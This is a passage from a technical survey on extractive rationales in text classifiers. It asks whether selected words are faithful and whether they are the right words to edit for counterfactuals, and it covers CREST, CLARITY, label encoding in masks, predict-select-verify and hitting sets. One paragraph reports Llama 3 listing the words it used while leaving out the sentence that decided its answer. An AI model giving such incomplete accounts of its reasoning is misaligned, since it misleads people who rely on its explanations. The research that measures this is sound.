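Here *z*\* is the rationale that the first extractor selected from the original text, and *z̃*\* marks the words that the editor inserted or substituted. Suppose the first extractor selected "only", "disappointed" and "short", and the new extractor selects "Iran", "disappointed" and "short". The new extractor has added "Iran" and missed "only", so the first part of the penalty is 2. In the edited review, *z̃*\* marks "really", "pleased" and "moving", and a similar penalty applies if the new extractor selects anything else. If the editor writes more words than it removed, the budget for the edited text grows in proportion.

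The agreement term pulls *z* towards the first extractor's choice and *z̃* towards the places where the editor wrote, without comparing the two directly. The two rationales still tend to match because the editor wrote where the first extractor had chosen. If the first extractor overlooked "Iran", this term discourages the new extractor from selecting it, even if the word predicts the label well.

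Treviso and colleagues compared this method with training on the original texts alone and with simply adding edits to the training data. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five random seeds. Contrast IMDB and revised IMDB are sets of film reviews that include versions people rewrote to reverse the label, and revised SNLI contains sentence pairs rewritten in the same way. Yelp contains business reviews, and Hard SNLI is a more difficult selection of sentence pairs.

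| Test set | No edits | Human edits added | CREST edits added | CREST edits in two flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast IMDB | 88.5 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Revised IMDB | 91.4 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Yelp | 88.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Hard SNLI | 73.7 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Revised SNLI | 71.1 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 67.0 |

CREST's edits modestly improved results on film reviews. The score on contrast IMDB rose from 88.5 to 89.7, a gain about the size of the standard deviation between seeds. Human edits did better on that test, although they enlarged the training set by only 8%, while CREST's edits doubled it.

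Accuracy on revised SNLI fell from 71.1 to 67.0, a much larger change than the variation between seeds. The cause seems to be the two-flow training and probably not the edits, since adding the edits as ordinary training data raised accuracy slightly, to 71.6. The agreement term had 100 times the weight on SNLI that it had on film reviews (λ = 0.1 against 0.001), which may have contributed. Treviso and colleagues chose these weights for accuracy on ordinary validation data, so the tuning did not account for accuracy on rewritten pairs.

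Treviso and colleagues also measured how well the rationales matched human highlights, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unmarked one. AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.690 on film reviews and from 0.774 to 0.781 on sentence pairs. They describe their method as ahead by a large margin, but the gain on film reviews is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02.

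### Better accuracy without better rationales

Even if edits make a classifier more accurate on difficult texts, the extractor may not have found the words that matter.

The accuracy is that of a new model trained after the edits were made. The new model could learn a lot about sentiment from the edits even if they misrepresent how the old model used the original review.

Edits that failed to change the prediction also seem to be useful for training. Treviso and colleagues trained one version of CREST-Rationalization on all of its edits and another on only the roughly 85% that the extractor's own predictor had validated. The version trained on all the edits was 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate on each of the seven sentiment test sets. These differences are mostly within the variation between seeds, and the unfiltered set is also larger. But if the benefit came from rewriting the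 decisive words, removing the edits that had failed to change the label should have helped. Results on the sentiment sets were mixed for plain data augmentation, which adds the edits as extra training examples, and results on SNLI were mixed for both methods.

The number of edits added to the training set also affects accuracy. On Yelp, accuracy was 89.8% after adding validated edits equal to 4% of the training set, but 88.0% after adding all of them, slightly lower than with no edits. The same extractor chose the spans in both cases, so its faithfulness cannot explain the difference.

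Wen and colleagues compared AutoCAD with FlipDA, a method that blanks out random spans and fills them using T5 without further training. For a BERT classifier trained on sentence pairs, average accuracy on unfamiliar and difficult test sets was 60.4% without edits, 66.4% with ten rounds of FlipDA, and 70.9% with ten rounds of AutoCAD. Editing random spans thus produced more than half of AutoCAD's improvement. AutoCAD's better-chosen spans may account for some of the remainder, but its editor also had special training, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

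Back-translation rewords a text by translating it into another language and back, without using a rationale or changing the label. Applied to film-review sentences, it raised a RoBERTa-large classifier's average accuracy on the harder sentiment tests from 90.1% to 92.8%, compared with 94.0% for AutoCAD. Some of the benefit of edited texts may therefore come from training on more varied wording, though back-translation did not help on sentence pairs. To show that the choice of spans matters, an experimenter would have to keep the editor, the filter and the number of edits the same, and change only where the blanks go.

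### Changing the model's selections instead of the text

All these methods introduce new words, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the words they replaced. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CLARITY, a system that needs no editor. Users change what the model selected from the text, or what it inferred from that selection, without changing the text itself.

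In CLARITY, an extractor selects spans, a second component converts them into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier predicts the label from that list. Each number represents the strength of a "concept", which Bailleux and colleagues intend to be a feature people can interpret, such as a kind of praise. The model learns the concepts without concept labels, so they are numbered instead of named. The version for film-review sentences has fifty concepts.

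In principle, the user could intervene in either of the first two stages. For the film review, they could take "disappointed" out of the selection and put "Iran" in, then see whether the label changed. Or they could set one concept *c*ᵢ to 0 or 1, leave the others as they were, and compute the change in the predicted probability:

Δ*p* = *f*(*c*′) − *f*(*c*)

Setting a concept to 0 is meant to test whether it is necessary for the prediction, and setting it to 1 is meant to test whether it is sufficient.

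Bailleux and colleagues tested the concept interventions on five texts. In four of them, the probability of a positive label stayed close to 1 whichever of the top concepts they changed. In the fifth, it was close to 0 for every concept. They interpret the fifth result as a dramatic reversal, but the probability would also be close to 0 if the model had labelled the text negative from the start and the interventions had no effect. Under either interpretation, no concept had an effect distinct from the others.

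A likely reason is that the concepts overlapped. The ten most active ones all switched on in the same twenty examples, so changing one left nine others carrying much the same information. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that the concepts may act as a unit, which may make individual concepts harder to interpret. An optional connection also lets the classifier use a summary of the whole text alongside the concepts, so when it is on, a prediction can stay the same even when the concepts change.

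The most direct way to test whether a rationale marks the right words to edit is to change the selected spans. CLARITY makes it possible to do this without an editor's new words affecting the result, but the published experiments don't include such a test.

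## Is a rationale faithful because the predictor sees nothing else?

The best argument for trusting an extractor's rationale is that the predictor receives no other words. If "disappointed" is all the predictor gets from the film review, its output can only depend on "disappointed". Brinner and Zarrieß write that the predictor in Lei and colleagues' design uses only the rationale, which ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing. Researchers often call extracted rationales faithful by construction because they have this guarantee, while highlights based on an ordinary classifier's gradients or attention weights do not.

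If "Iran" contributed nothing to the prediction, rewriting it would be pointless, and an editor could search for a successful edit within the rationale alone.

The guarantee does hold for the predictor. But the predictor is only half of the model, and the extractor reads the whole text. Write *s* for the extractor and *p* for the predictor. The full model is

*m*(*x*) = *p*(*s*(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

where *s*(*x*) is the mask and ⊙ blanks out the words that the mask excludes. The text *x* appears twice on the right. If the mask stays fixed, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" can't affect *p*, which never receives either word. But the change can alter *s*(*x*), and then *p* receives different words. An unselected word can therefore affect the prediction of *m* by affecting the selection.

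In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways a rationale can be unfaithful even when the predictor sees nothing else. The extractor can encode the label in the pattern of its selection, or it can reach a label using one span and pass a different span to the predictor.

### A label hidden in the mask

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct an extreme case. An ordinary classifier reads the full review, and an extractor selects the first word if the classifier predicts positive and the first two words if it predicts negative. A predictor trained on these selections can get the label by counting the words.

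For the film review, the rationale would be "Interesting movie" and the label negative. The predictor would receive nothing else, so the rationale would pass the usual test of faithfulness. But changing these words to "Superb film" would not change the label unless the hidden classifier happened to respond to the new words.

Neither high accuracy nor a sensible-looking rationale rules out such a code. The model in this example is as accurate as the hidden classifier. Zheng and colleagues' second version of the extractor selects the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's prediction. Most readers would accept those words as an explanation, although the label still comes from a classifier they know nothing about.

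Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour the code even if nobody builds it deliberately. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input positions as labels, and training penalises longer selections. Then the best solution selects at most one position per input, because the choice of position can indicate the label. There are 120 ways to select three words from a ten-word review, far more than are needed to indicate one of two sentiment labels.

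Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. An existing method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. They gave the same pixels to a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which had learned to classify from random subsets of pixels and so could not have learned L2X's code. EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

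Jacovi and Goldberg looked for a similar signal in text models. They trained another classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The table shows this classifier's accuracy in percent on film reviews (IMDB), news stories with four topics (AG News) and product reviews (Elec). In some cases, they could not get the training to work.

| Source of the mask | IMDB | AG News | Elec |
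|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei's design | 69.1 | 41.4 | 60.8 |
| Bastings's design | – | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 35.4 | 58.4 |

The masks clearly carry some information about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the predictor might not use this information, but that nothing guarantees it doesn't. For example, if unhappy reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end, an extractor that looks for opinions will select later words in negative reviews. The mask will then predict the label even if the predictor attends only to the words.

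They also tried predicting decisions from the rationale's length and its counts of capitals and various punctuation marks. For Lei's design on IMDB, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 51.2% from the same counts over the full text. For FRESH it was 52.5%, barely above the full-text figure. FRESH does better on IMDB in both experiments, perhaps because its extractor receives no feedback from the predictor.

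Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let *v* be a set of word positions, *a* the words in those positions, and *E*ᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the extractor selects exactly *v*. A rationale is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

*y* is not independent of *E*ᵥ, given *x*ᵥ = *a*.

The extractor's choice of words can provide information about the label that the words themselves do not. Suppose half of all reviews that begin "Interesting movie" are positive. If Zheng and colleagues' extractor selects exactly those two words, the review is almost certainly negative. That extra certainty comes entirely from the selection, so rewriting the words may not remove it.

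### Using one word and passing on another

A subtler failure can occur even when the selected word matters to the predictor. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, the extractor uses "Iran" to conclude that the review is negative. It then selects "disappointed", because it has learned from human highlights and that word will lead the predictor to the same label.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose only 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since many say "not disappointed". The extractor, however, passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative, and 95% of those reviews are negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat the word as near-conclusive, without receiving the other evidence the extractor used to classify the review.

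The rationale accurately shows what the predictor received, but using it to choose the edit still results in changing the wrong word. Replacing "disappointed" with "pleased" doesn't change the word that the extractor's conclusion was based on.

Puli and colleagues describe a similar case that doesn't depend on human highlights. Their imaginary reviews take the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was [adjective]" or "The movie was [adjective], but the day was not great." Taken alone, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great". Given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an extractor could therefore use "not great" to classify the review as negative but select "terrible", which describes the day. An editor that relied on this rationale might produce "My day was wonderful, but the movie was not great", which is still a bad review.

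Extractors can also leave out a word that determines which other words matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient with chest pain has a troponin test for heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An extractor can use the troponin result to select the appropriate image, then omit the result itself. The predictor can infer from the type of image how to interpret it. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training with a penalty on length favours this omission. In their tests on artificial data with one such controlling feature, three jointly trained methods selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the method and dataset.

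Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the input, as with EVAL-X. The predictor cannot learn a code from the extractor's selections because it is never trained on them. In the same artificial tests, REAL-X always selected the controlling feature. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X still reached 86.7% when given REAL-X's selections.

Even so, Puli and colleagues found encoding in REAL-X when they limited it to one selection. They built images from four patches in which a colour determined whether the label, cat or dog, came from the upper or lower animal photograph. REAL-X selected the correct photograph every time and always left out the colour, since it could not include both. EVAL-X does not reliably detect this, because it can score an encoding selection above a non-encoding one that predicts the label less well. Puli and colleagues propose a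 score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for the information about the label that the act of selection adds. It ranked every encoding method in their experiments below the non-encoding ones, but it relies on trained models to estimate that information and can be wrong if they are.

This matters for editing because the controlling word may be the easiest one to change. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to classify short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They also told it to list every word it had used. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Swapping the second sentence would reverse the meaning without changing any listed word.

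### Correlations that selection creates

The examples so far start with a real signal in the text. Liu and colleagues argue that training can also produce rationales from words unrelated to the label.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 beer reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the extractor happens to select a full stop from 400 positive reviews and only 100 negative ones. The predictor then receives full stops from 500 reviews, 80% of them positive. It learns to associate full stops with the positive label, which rewards the extractor for selecting more of them from positive reviews. The extractor's selection created this correlation, which was absent from the original data. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, *P*(*Y*|*T*) = *P*(*Y*) for a meaningless pattern *T*, but *P*(*Y*|*T*, *g*) can differ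 from *P*(*Y*) once an extractor *g* chooses when to select *T*.

They show a real beer review for which the model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance but gave a single full stop as its rationale, which would leave an editor with no words to edit. They admit they picked this example for effect.

Their main demonstration is less convincing than it looks. They trained an extractor only to select about 10% of each review, with no incentive to choose useful words, and then trained a predictor on these random selections, which reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so the selections contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews. It may largely have memorised meaningless details of the training texts, which is a different problem from an extractor systematically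 selecting full stops from positive reviews.

In a second, more direct test, they train an attacker, another extractor that selects words from each review to make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. The attacks had a high success rate against Lei's design. Some may have worked by finding genuine praise in a negative review, so the success rate may overstate how often the attacks exploited meaningless patterns.

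Liu and colleagues then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selections, a method they call A2I. This reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%, close to chance. Overlap with human highlights rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance at a 10% budget, and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. However, these are gains in plausibility, and they come from a single random seed, although overlap can vary widely between seeds.

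A2I also does little about the "disappointed" problem, because "disappointed" does carry sentiment. If the extractor passes the word on from negative reviews and the attacker passes it on equally often from positive ones, the predictor learns a target of 1 for "negative" in the first case and 0.5 in the second. It therefore settles on 0.75 and still predicts negative. Liu and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that their method does not destroy useful signals, but the method also preserves the predictor's response to "disappointed" whether or not the extractor was relying on "Iran".

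Some misleading correlations are already in the training data. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, describe a legal case in which a man punched another during a quarrel, and the victim fell, hit his head and died. A model may predict intentional homicide instead of manslaughter because words for violence and death often appear with intentional homicide, the more common charge. It may then select those words and leave out the ones that indicate negligence. Their method adjusts for how strongly each label is associated with the text. They also trace some correlations between rationales and labels to the constraint that keeps rationales short. An extractor trained on perfectly balanced data could therefore still select misleading spans.

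### Selecting again after the edit

An edit changes the text, and the extractor then reads the new text and makes a new selection. Let *h* = *s*(*x*) be the original mask and *x*′ the edited text. There are two predictions to compare:

- with the old mask held fixed, *p*(*h* ⊙ *x*′);
- with selection re-run, *p*(*s*(*x*′) ⊙ *x*′), which is *m*(*x*′).

The user gets only the prediction made after selection is re-run on the edited input. Holding the mask fixed shows only what the predictor would do if it received the new words in the old positions.

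In a small select-then-predict model, the label can depend on a word the predictor never sees. The extractor selects one word from the review "Interesting movie about Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It selects the most negative word if the review contains "Iran" and the most positive word otherwise. The predictor labels "disappointed" and "short" negative, and "interesting" and "pleased" positive.

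| Edit | Old mask held fixed | Selection re-run |
|---|---|---|
| None | disappointed: negative | disappointed: negative |
| "disappointed" to "pleased" | pleased: positive | short: negative |
| "Iran" to "Hawaii" | disappointed: negative | interesting: positive |
| Both | pleased: positive | pleased: positive |

Rewriting the rationale changes the prediction only if the mask stays fixed. If the extractor runs again, it still detects "Iran" and selects "short" instead, so the prediction stays the same. Rewriting "Iran", which was never in the rationale, has no effect with the old mask but reverses the prediction when the extractor runs again.

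Comparing the two predictions could therefore help diagnose how an edit affects the label. This is an inference from the definition of *m* and would need testing in practice. If the label changes with the mask fixed but not when selection is re-run, the new words changed the predictor's output, but the extractor then selected something that cancelled their effect. If the label changes only when selection is re-run, the edit worked by changing the selection. If no replacement, however strong, changes the label while the mask is fixed, the predictor may be using the pattern of the mask rather than the words, as in Zheng and colleagues' counting example.

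A disagreement doesn't prove that the extractor is hiding anything, because even an extractor that hides nothing should make a new selection when the text changes. After "disappointed" is removed, it might reasonably select the next most negative word. Agreement doesn't prove that the extractor hides nothing either, as the last row of the table shows. When the editor replaces one word with several, someone also has to decide which of them the old mask covers. CREST's agreement term, which pulls the new extractor towards the editor's words, should make the two predictions agree more often, but it doesn't show why the first extractor chose the span.

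Extractors often change their selections even after trivial edits. Zheng and colleagues replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives in film-review sentences with synonyms, such as "author" for "writer", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings's design and 22.6% for Lei's. For Bastings's design, over 70% of the words that entered or left the rationale were not the replaced word, and many were five or more words away. The figures may slightly overstate the instability of Bastings's design, because Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a weight above zero as selected, so a tiny change in weight could count as a change of rationale.

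Graduate students with a background in machine learning could not predict these changes. After seeing ten examples, they matched rationales to the original and altered sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, about what guessing would achieve. If synonyms can change the rationale this often, an edit designed to reverse the label will probably change it too, and a test that keeps the old mask will miss the effect.

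### Predicting before selecting

To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order. In predict-select-verify, the predictor first labels the full text, giving *ŷ* = *p*(*x*). The extractor then looks for a rationale *h* that satisfies *p*(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*, and the final step checks that the equality holds. Because the predictor has to handle both full texts and fragments, Jacovi and Goldberg fine-tune BERT on full texts and on random selections of their words.

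This has an advantage over select-then-predict models, which often lose accuracy. Compared with a classifier that reads the full text, Lei's design made 22% more errors on IMDB and 160% more on a smaller set of film reviews. FRESH made 15% and 20% more. The increase for Bastings's design ranged from zero on one sentiment task to 199% on AG News. Jacovi and Goldberg took many of these figures from earlier papers that used different architectures, so the figures don't show which design is best.

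Lost accuracy also means that the rationale explains a different model's predictions. If an error rate of 5% rises by 160%, it becomes 13%, so the two models must predict different labels for at least 8% of texts. Anyone trying to change the full-text model's prediction would be relying on a rationale from a model that sometimes predicts a different label. Predict-select-verify avoids this because its prediction is the full-text model's prediction.

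The model labels the text before the extractor runs, so the extractor can't affect the label. This removes the conflict between keeping the original mask and selecting words again after an edit, because the model's answer to the edited text *x*′ is just *p*(*x*′). The extractor can still lead to a useless edit, but it can't undo a successful one by selecting different words.

Jacovi and Goldberg claim three guarantees for the rationale: it supports the decision, the extractor chose it afterwards, and it is sufficient for the decision. They do not claim that it contains everything the predictor used. Many different rationales may pass the check, and an editor needs to know which of them to rewrite.

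The check can be very easy to pass when there are only two labels. If the predictor labels a lone full stop negative, a full stop will pass as the rationale for every review the predictor labels negative. Zheng and colleagues object more generally that a text with most of its words masked is unlike the texts a classifier normally reads, so the classifier's prediction may be arbitrary. Training the predictor on random selections should help, but it could still make odd predictions for particular fragments.

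Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction, provided people can understand how the extractor works. They want the extractor to collect all the relevant evidence without favouring a label, and leave the decision to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such an extractor could work as a summariser, but only if it was trained without access to the classification task, and they knew of no model that met this condition. FRESH does not meet it, because its importance scores come from a classifier trained on the same labels.

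Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that a rationale can pass the check and still be trivial, so they add the contrastive procedure, which looks for the smallest addition needed to restore the original label. In one example, BERT classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it would have chosen business. Adding back any one of three headline words, "Siemens", "Cell" (from "Cellphone") or "Users", was enough to restore the mistake. Each word would pass as evidence for the wrong label, but an editor who replaced only "Siemens" would leave two others that were each sufficient to produce it.

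## Are the words that suffice for a prediction the words to change?

A faithful rationale can still be the wrong place to edit. Suppose two classifiers read the review "The plot is dull and the acting wooden" and respond only to the words "dull" and "wooden". The either-word classifier labels a review negative if it contains at least one of these words, and the both-words classifier does so only if it contains both. Each classifier labels all other reviews positive.

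| Edit | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | negative | negative |
| "dull" to "lively" | negative | positive |
| "wooden" to "warm" | negative | positive |
| Both | positive | positive |

Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "wooden", and either word is enough for the classifier to label it negative. An extractor can select only "dull", which is sufficient for the label and does affect the classifier. But an editor that rewrites only "dull" will fail, because "wooden" still makes the review negative. If the classifier instead needs both words to label the review negative, the extractor has to select both, but an editor that rewrites both makes one more change than it needs to.

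### Hitting sets

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a general result that covers both cases. They define a set of words as sufficient if, while those words stay as they are, no change to the rest of the text can alter the prediction. A contrastive set is one whose words can be changed to alter the prediction while the rest of the text stays the same. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that if any word were removed, the set would no longer meet its definition.

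A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. It is minimal if removing any member would leave one of the sets unhit. The contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the smallest sufficient sets, and vice versa.

An edit that leaves every word of some sufficient set unchanged cannot change the label, because those words still determine it. If the editor may change at least one word in every sufficient set, the words it leaves alone no longer determine the label, so some choice of new words will change it.

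A third example is a formula from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020). It outputs 1 if 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Each *x* is 0 or 1, and here all three are 1.

| Model | Smallest sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word classifier | {dull}, {wooden} | {dull, wooden} |
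| Both-words classifier | {dull, wooden} | {dull}, {wooden} |
| Weighted sum | {*x*₁, *x*₂}, {*x*₁, *x*₃} | {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} |

In the weighted sum, *x*₁ and either *x*₂ or *x*₃ add up to 0.5, which is enough for the prediction. Setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the output. Setting *x*₂ to 0 leaves the total at 0.5, so *x*₃ also has to change to alter the output.

If a rationale is one of the smallest sufficient sets, every successful edit must change at least one of its words. But an edit confined to the rationale can succeed only if the rationale shares a word with every other sufficient set. The rationale {*x*₁, *x*₂} meets this condition because both sufficient sets contain *x*₁. The rationale {dull} does not, because {wooden} shares no word with it and keeps the label negative whatever the editor writes in place of "dull".

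*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, adds that a feature belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. Every word in such a rationale is therefore relevant to editing, but it may need to change together with words outside the rationale.

Predictions often have several sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for ensembles of small decision trees trained on six datasets, including tables on income, loans and reoffending. The average number of sufficient sets per prediction ranged from 1.8 to 59.2, depending on the dataset. Contrastive sets were slightly more numerous but tended to be smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features. An extractor returns only one rationale per text, so it may miss many alternatives. But many of the sufficient sets probably overlap, and the counts don't show how often an edit confined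 to one of them would fail.

Contrastive sets can also show what a model relies on. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. In one real image, they found many pixels that could each change the prediction alone, so every sufficient set must include all of them. Several were at the edge of the image. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to detect this defect.

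Listing every contrastive set would be impractical for a large text classifier. Even with a complete list, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

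### Masked words and free words

The hitting-set result does not apply directly to extracted rationales, because extractors use a weaker test of sufficiency. Formal sufficiency requires the label to stay the same under every possible replacement of the other words. An extractor's predictor is given only one such replacement, in which the other words are masked. A classifier might label "dull" negative on its own but "never dull" positive, in which case "dull" would pass the masked test but fail the formal one.

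The proof relies on the formal definition, under which fixing more words cannot weaken a guarantee. With masking, restoring a word can reverse the label, as "never" does here. The sets of words that pass the masked test therefore need not relate to the sets an editor should change in the way the proof describes.

Formal sufficiency is also hard to use with text, because a single word can have so many replacements. In the toy model from the first section, the review about Iran scores −5. Suppose "superb", at +6, is the strongest word in the vocabulary. Replacing any word except "interesting" with "superb" makes the review positive, so each of those words is a contrastive set by itself. The only smallest sufficient set is then the whole review apart from "interesting". This result is correct but gives almost no information about what the model relied on. If the editor may use only neutral replacements,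 "Iran" becomes both the only sufficient set and the only contrastive set. Which words count as decisive therefore depends on the replacements the test allows.

Masked tests also depend on how well a model handles missing words. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) looked for the fewest earlier words that would lead a language model to predict the same next word as it did from the full text. GPT-2, an early language model, behaved strangely on incomplete text. When it received only the word "the", placed somewhere other than the start, its top prediction was another "the". Further training on randomly chosen subsets of words largely corrected this.

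### Redundant evidence and tight budgets

Reviewers often make the same judgement several times, but an extractor gains little by selecting every instance. The training loss that Lei and colleagues use adds a penalty λ₁ for each selected word. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "wooden", the correct rating is 0, and the predictor returns 0.05 from "dull" alone, for a squared error of 0.0025. Adding "wooden" can reduce the error by at most 0.0025, so if λ₁ is larger than that, leaving the word out gives a lower loss (ignoring the penalty for scattered selections). A strict limit of one word would exclude it altogether.

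Vafa and colleagues' search has the same tendency. It adds the most helpful word at each step and stops as soon as the model makes the original prediction. They recognise that several sets of words may be equally small, but their method finds only one. This is a reasonable way to find a short explanation, but an editor also needs to know about the sets the search never reached.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, try to remove evidence from the unselected text. Their method, complement control, adds a second predictor that receives only the words outside the rationale. This complement predictor learns to predict the label, while the extractor learns to make that difficult. The extractor's loss includes the term

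L_g = max(L_p − L_c + *h*, 0)

where L_p is the loss of the ordinary predictor, L_c is the loss of the complement predictor, and *h* is the margin by which the second should exceed the first.

For the either-word classifier, suppose *h* is 0.5 and the extractor selects only "dull". Both predictors can identify the label, so both might have a loss of 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.5. If the extractor also selects "wooden", the complement predictor can do no better than chance between two labels, so its loss rises to about 0.69 and the penalty falls to zero. The unselected text no longer contains a sufficient set, so an edit inside the rationale can succeed.

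Yu, Chang and colleagues tested this on passages about the appearance of beers, with rationales averaging about eight words. The table shows the percentage accuracy of predictors in identifying the sentiment from the selected words and from the remaining words. The label-first extractor predicts the label from the full text before selecting a rationale for it.

| Extractor | Selected words | Remaining words |
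|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei's design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei's design, with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label-first, with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Complement control made a large difference to the label-first extractor, which otherwise left nearly all the evidence in the unselected words. That extractor was probably encoding the label in its choice of words, a failure described in the previous section. For Lei's design, complement control reduced accuracy on the unselected words by only 1.4 points.

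Even with complement control, a predictor could identify the sentiment about 73% of the time from the words outside the rationale, compared with 51.3% when the extractor selected every word and left none to read. People who read only the leftover words could also still find some evidence. They said there was too little to judge the sentiment in 54.0% of cases for the label-first extractor with complement control, and in 43.5% for Lei's design.

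Eight words were evidently too few to hold all the evidence. A larger budget could capture more of it but would give the editor more words to rewrite, as with CREST. The extra words may also be unnecessary, since the both-words classifier needs only one change however much evidence the rationale contains. A longer rationale is a safer place to search for an edit, but the editor may not need to rewrite all of it.

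The complement predictor also detects anything in the text that correlates with the label, whether or not the target model would use it. Yu, Chang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to identify the relationship between "software" and "company" in a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. With complement control, the extractor selected "working" and "loans" as well as the relevant phrase. They suggest that such words may correlate with the labels in the dataset.

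A mask optimised against the target model avoids this problem. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), Brinner and Zarrieß describe MaRC, which needs no trained extractor. It uses an existing classifier and adjusts the mask separately for each text, for any label the user chooses. As in their rationalized transformer predictor, the highlighted words should yield the label and the remaining words should not. They add the second condition because the first, combined with a penalty on length, finds only the smallest set of words that strongly indicates the label. For the either-word classifier, the second condition would favour highlighting "wooden" as well as "dull". However, MaRC tests words by fading them towards blanks, so it does not establish what would happen if an editor replaced them.

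### The label you want changes the words to edit

With more than two labels, the words an editor should change may depend on the target label. Suppose a third classifier labels a review negative if it contains both "dull" and "wooden", neutral if it contains only one of them, and positive if it contains neither. An editor must change exactly one of the two words to make a negative review neutral, and both to make it positive.

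The smallest sufficient set for the negative label is {dull, wooden} in either case, and its minimal hitting sets are {dull} and {wooden}. Changing either word alone is therefore enough to change the label from negative to something else, but not enough to change it to positive. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their result covers only the general question "why not some other label?", not questions about a particular label.

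They describe a different procedure for reaching a particular label. It first lets every word vary and finds a version of the text with that label. It then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each one only if the label is still possible. For a positive review, restoring either "dull" or "wooden" makes the label impossible, so both must change. For a neutral review, the procedure keeps whichever of the two it restores first and changes the other.

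Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, train extractors to find evidence for any label the user specifies, including one the text doesn't have. To find evidence for "positive", one extractor selects words from positive reviews and another from negative reviews. A third network predicts which kind of review each selection came from. The first extractor is trained to select words that the third network classifies correctly, and the second to select words that it misclassifies.

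Suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The second extractor can select it from at most 5% of its reviews, so the word remains a useful clue. A full stop appears in nearly every review, so the second extractor can match any pattern of full stops that the first one produces. Both extractors therefore do best by selecting words like "excellent". Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of one another and the extractors select each word independently.

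In tests on Amazon book reviews that discussed both pros and cons, the extractor selected evidence against a review's actual label with 72.2% precision, but it found only 20.2% of the relevant words. In a beer review with a positive rating for appearance, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence. Its negative evidence was "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels to drink. Most readers would find this phrase negative, but changing it should not affect a rating for appearance.

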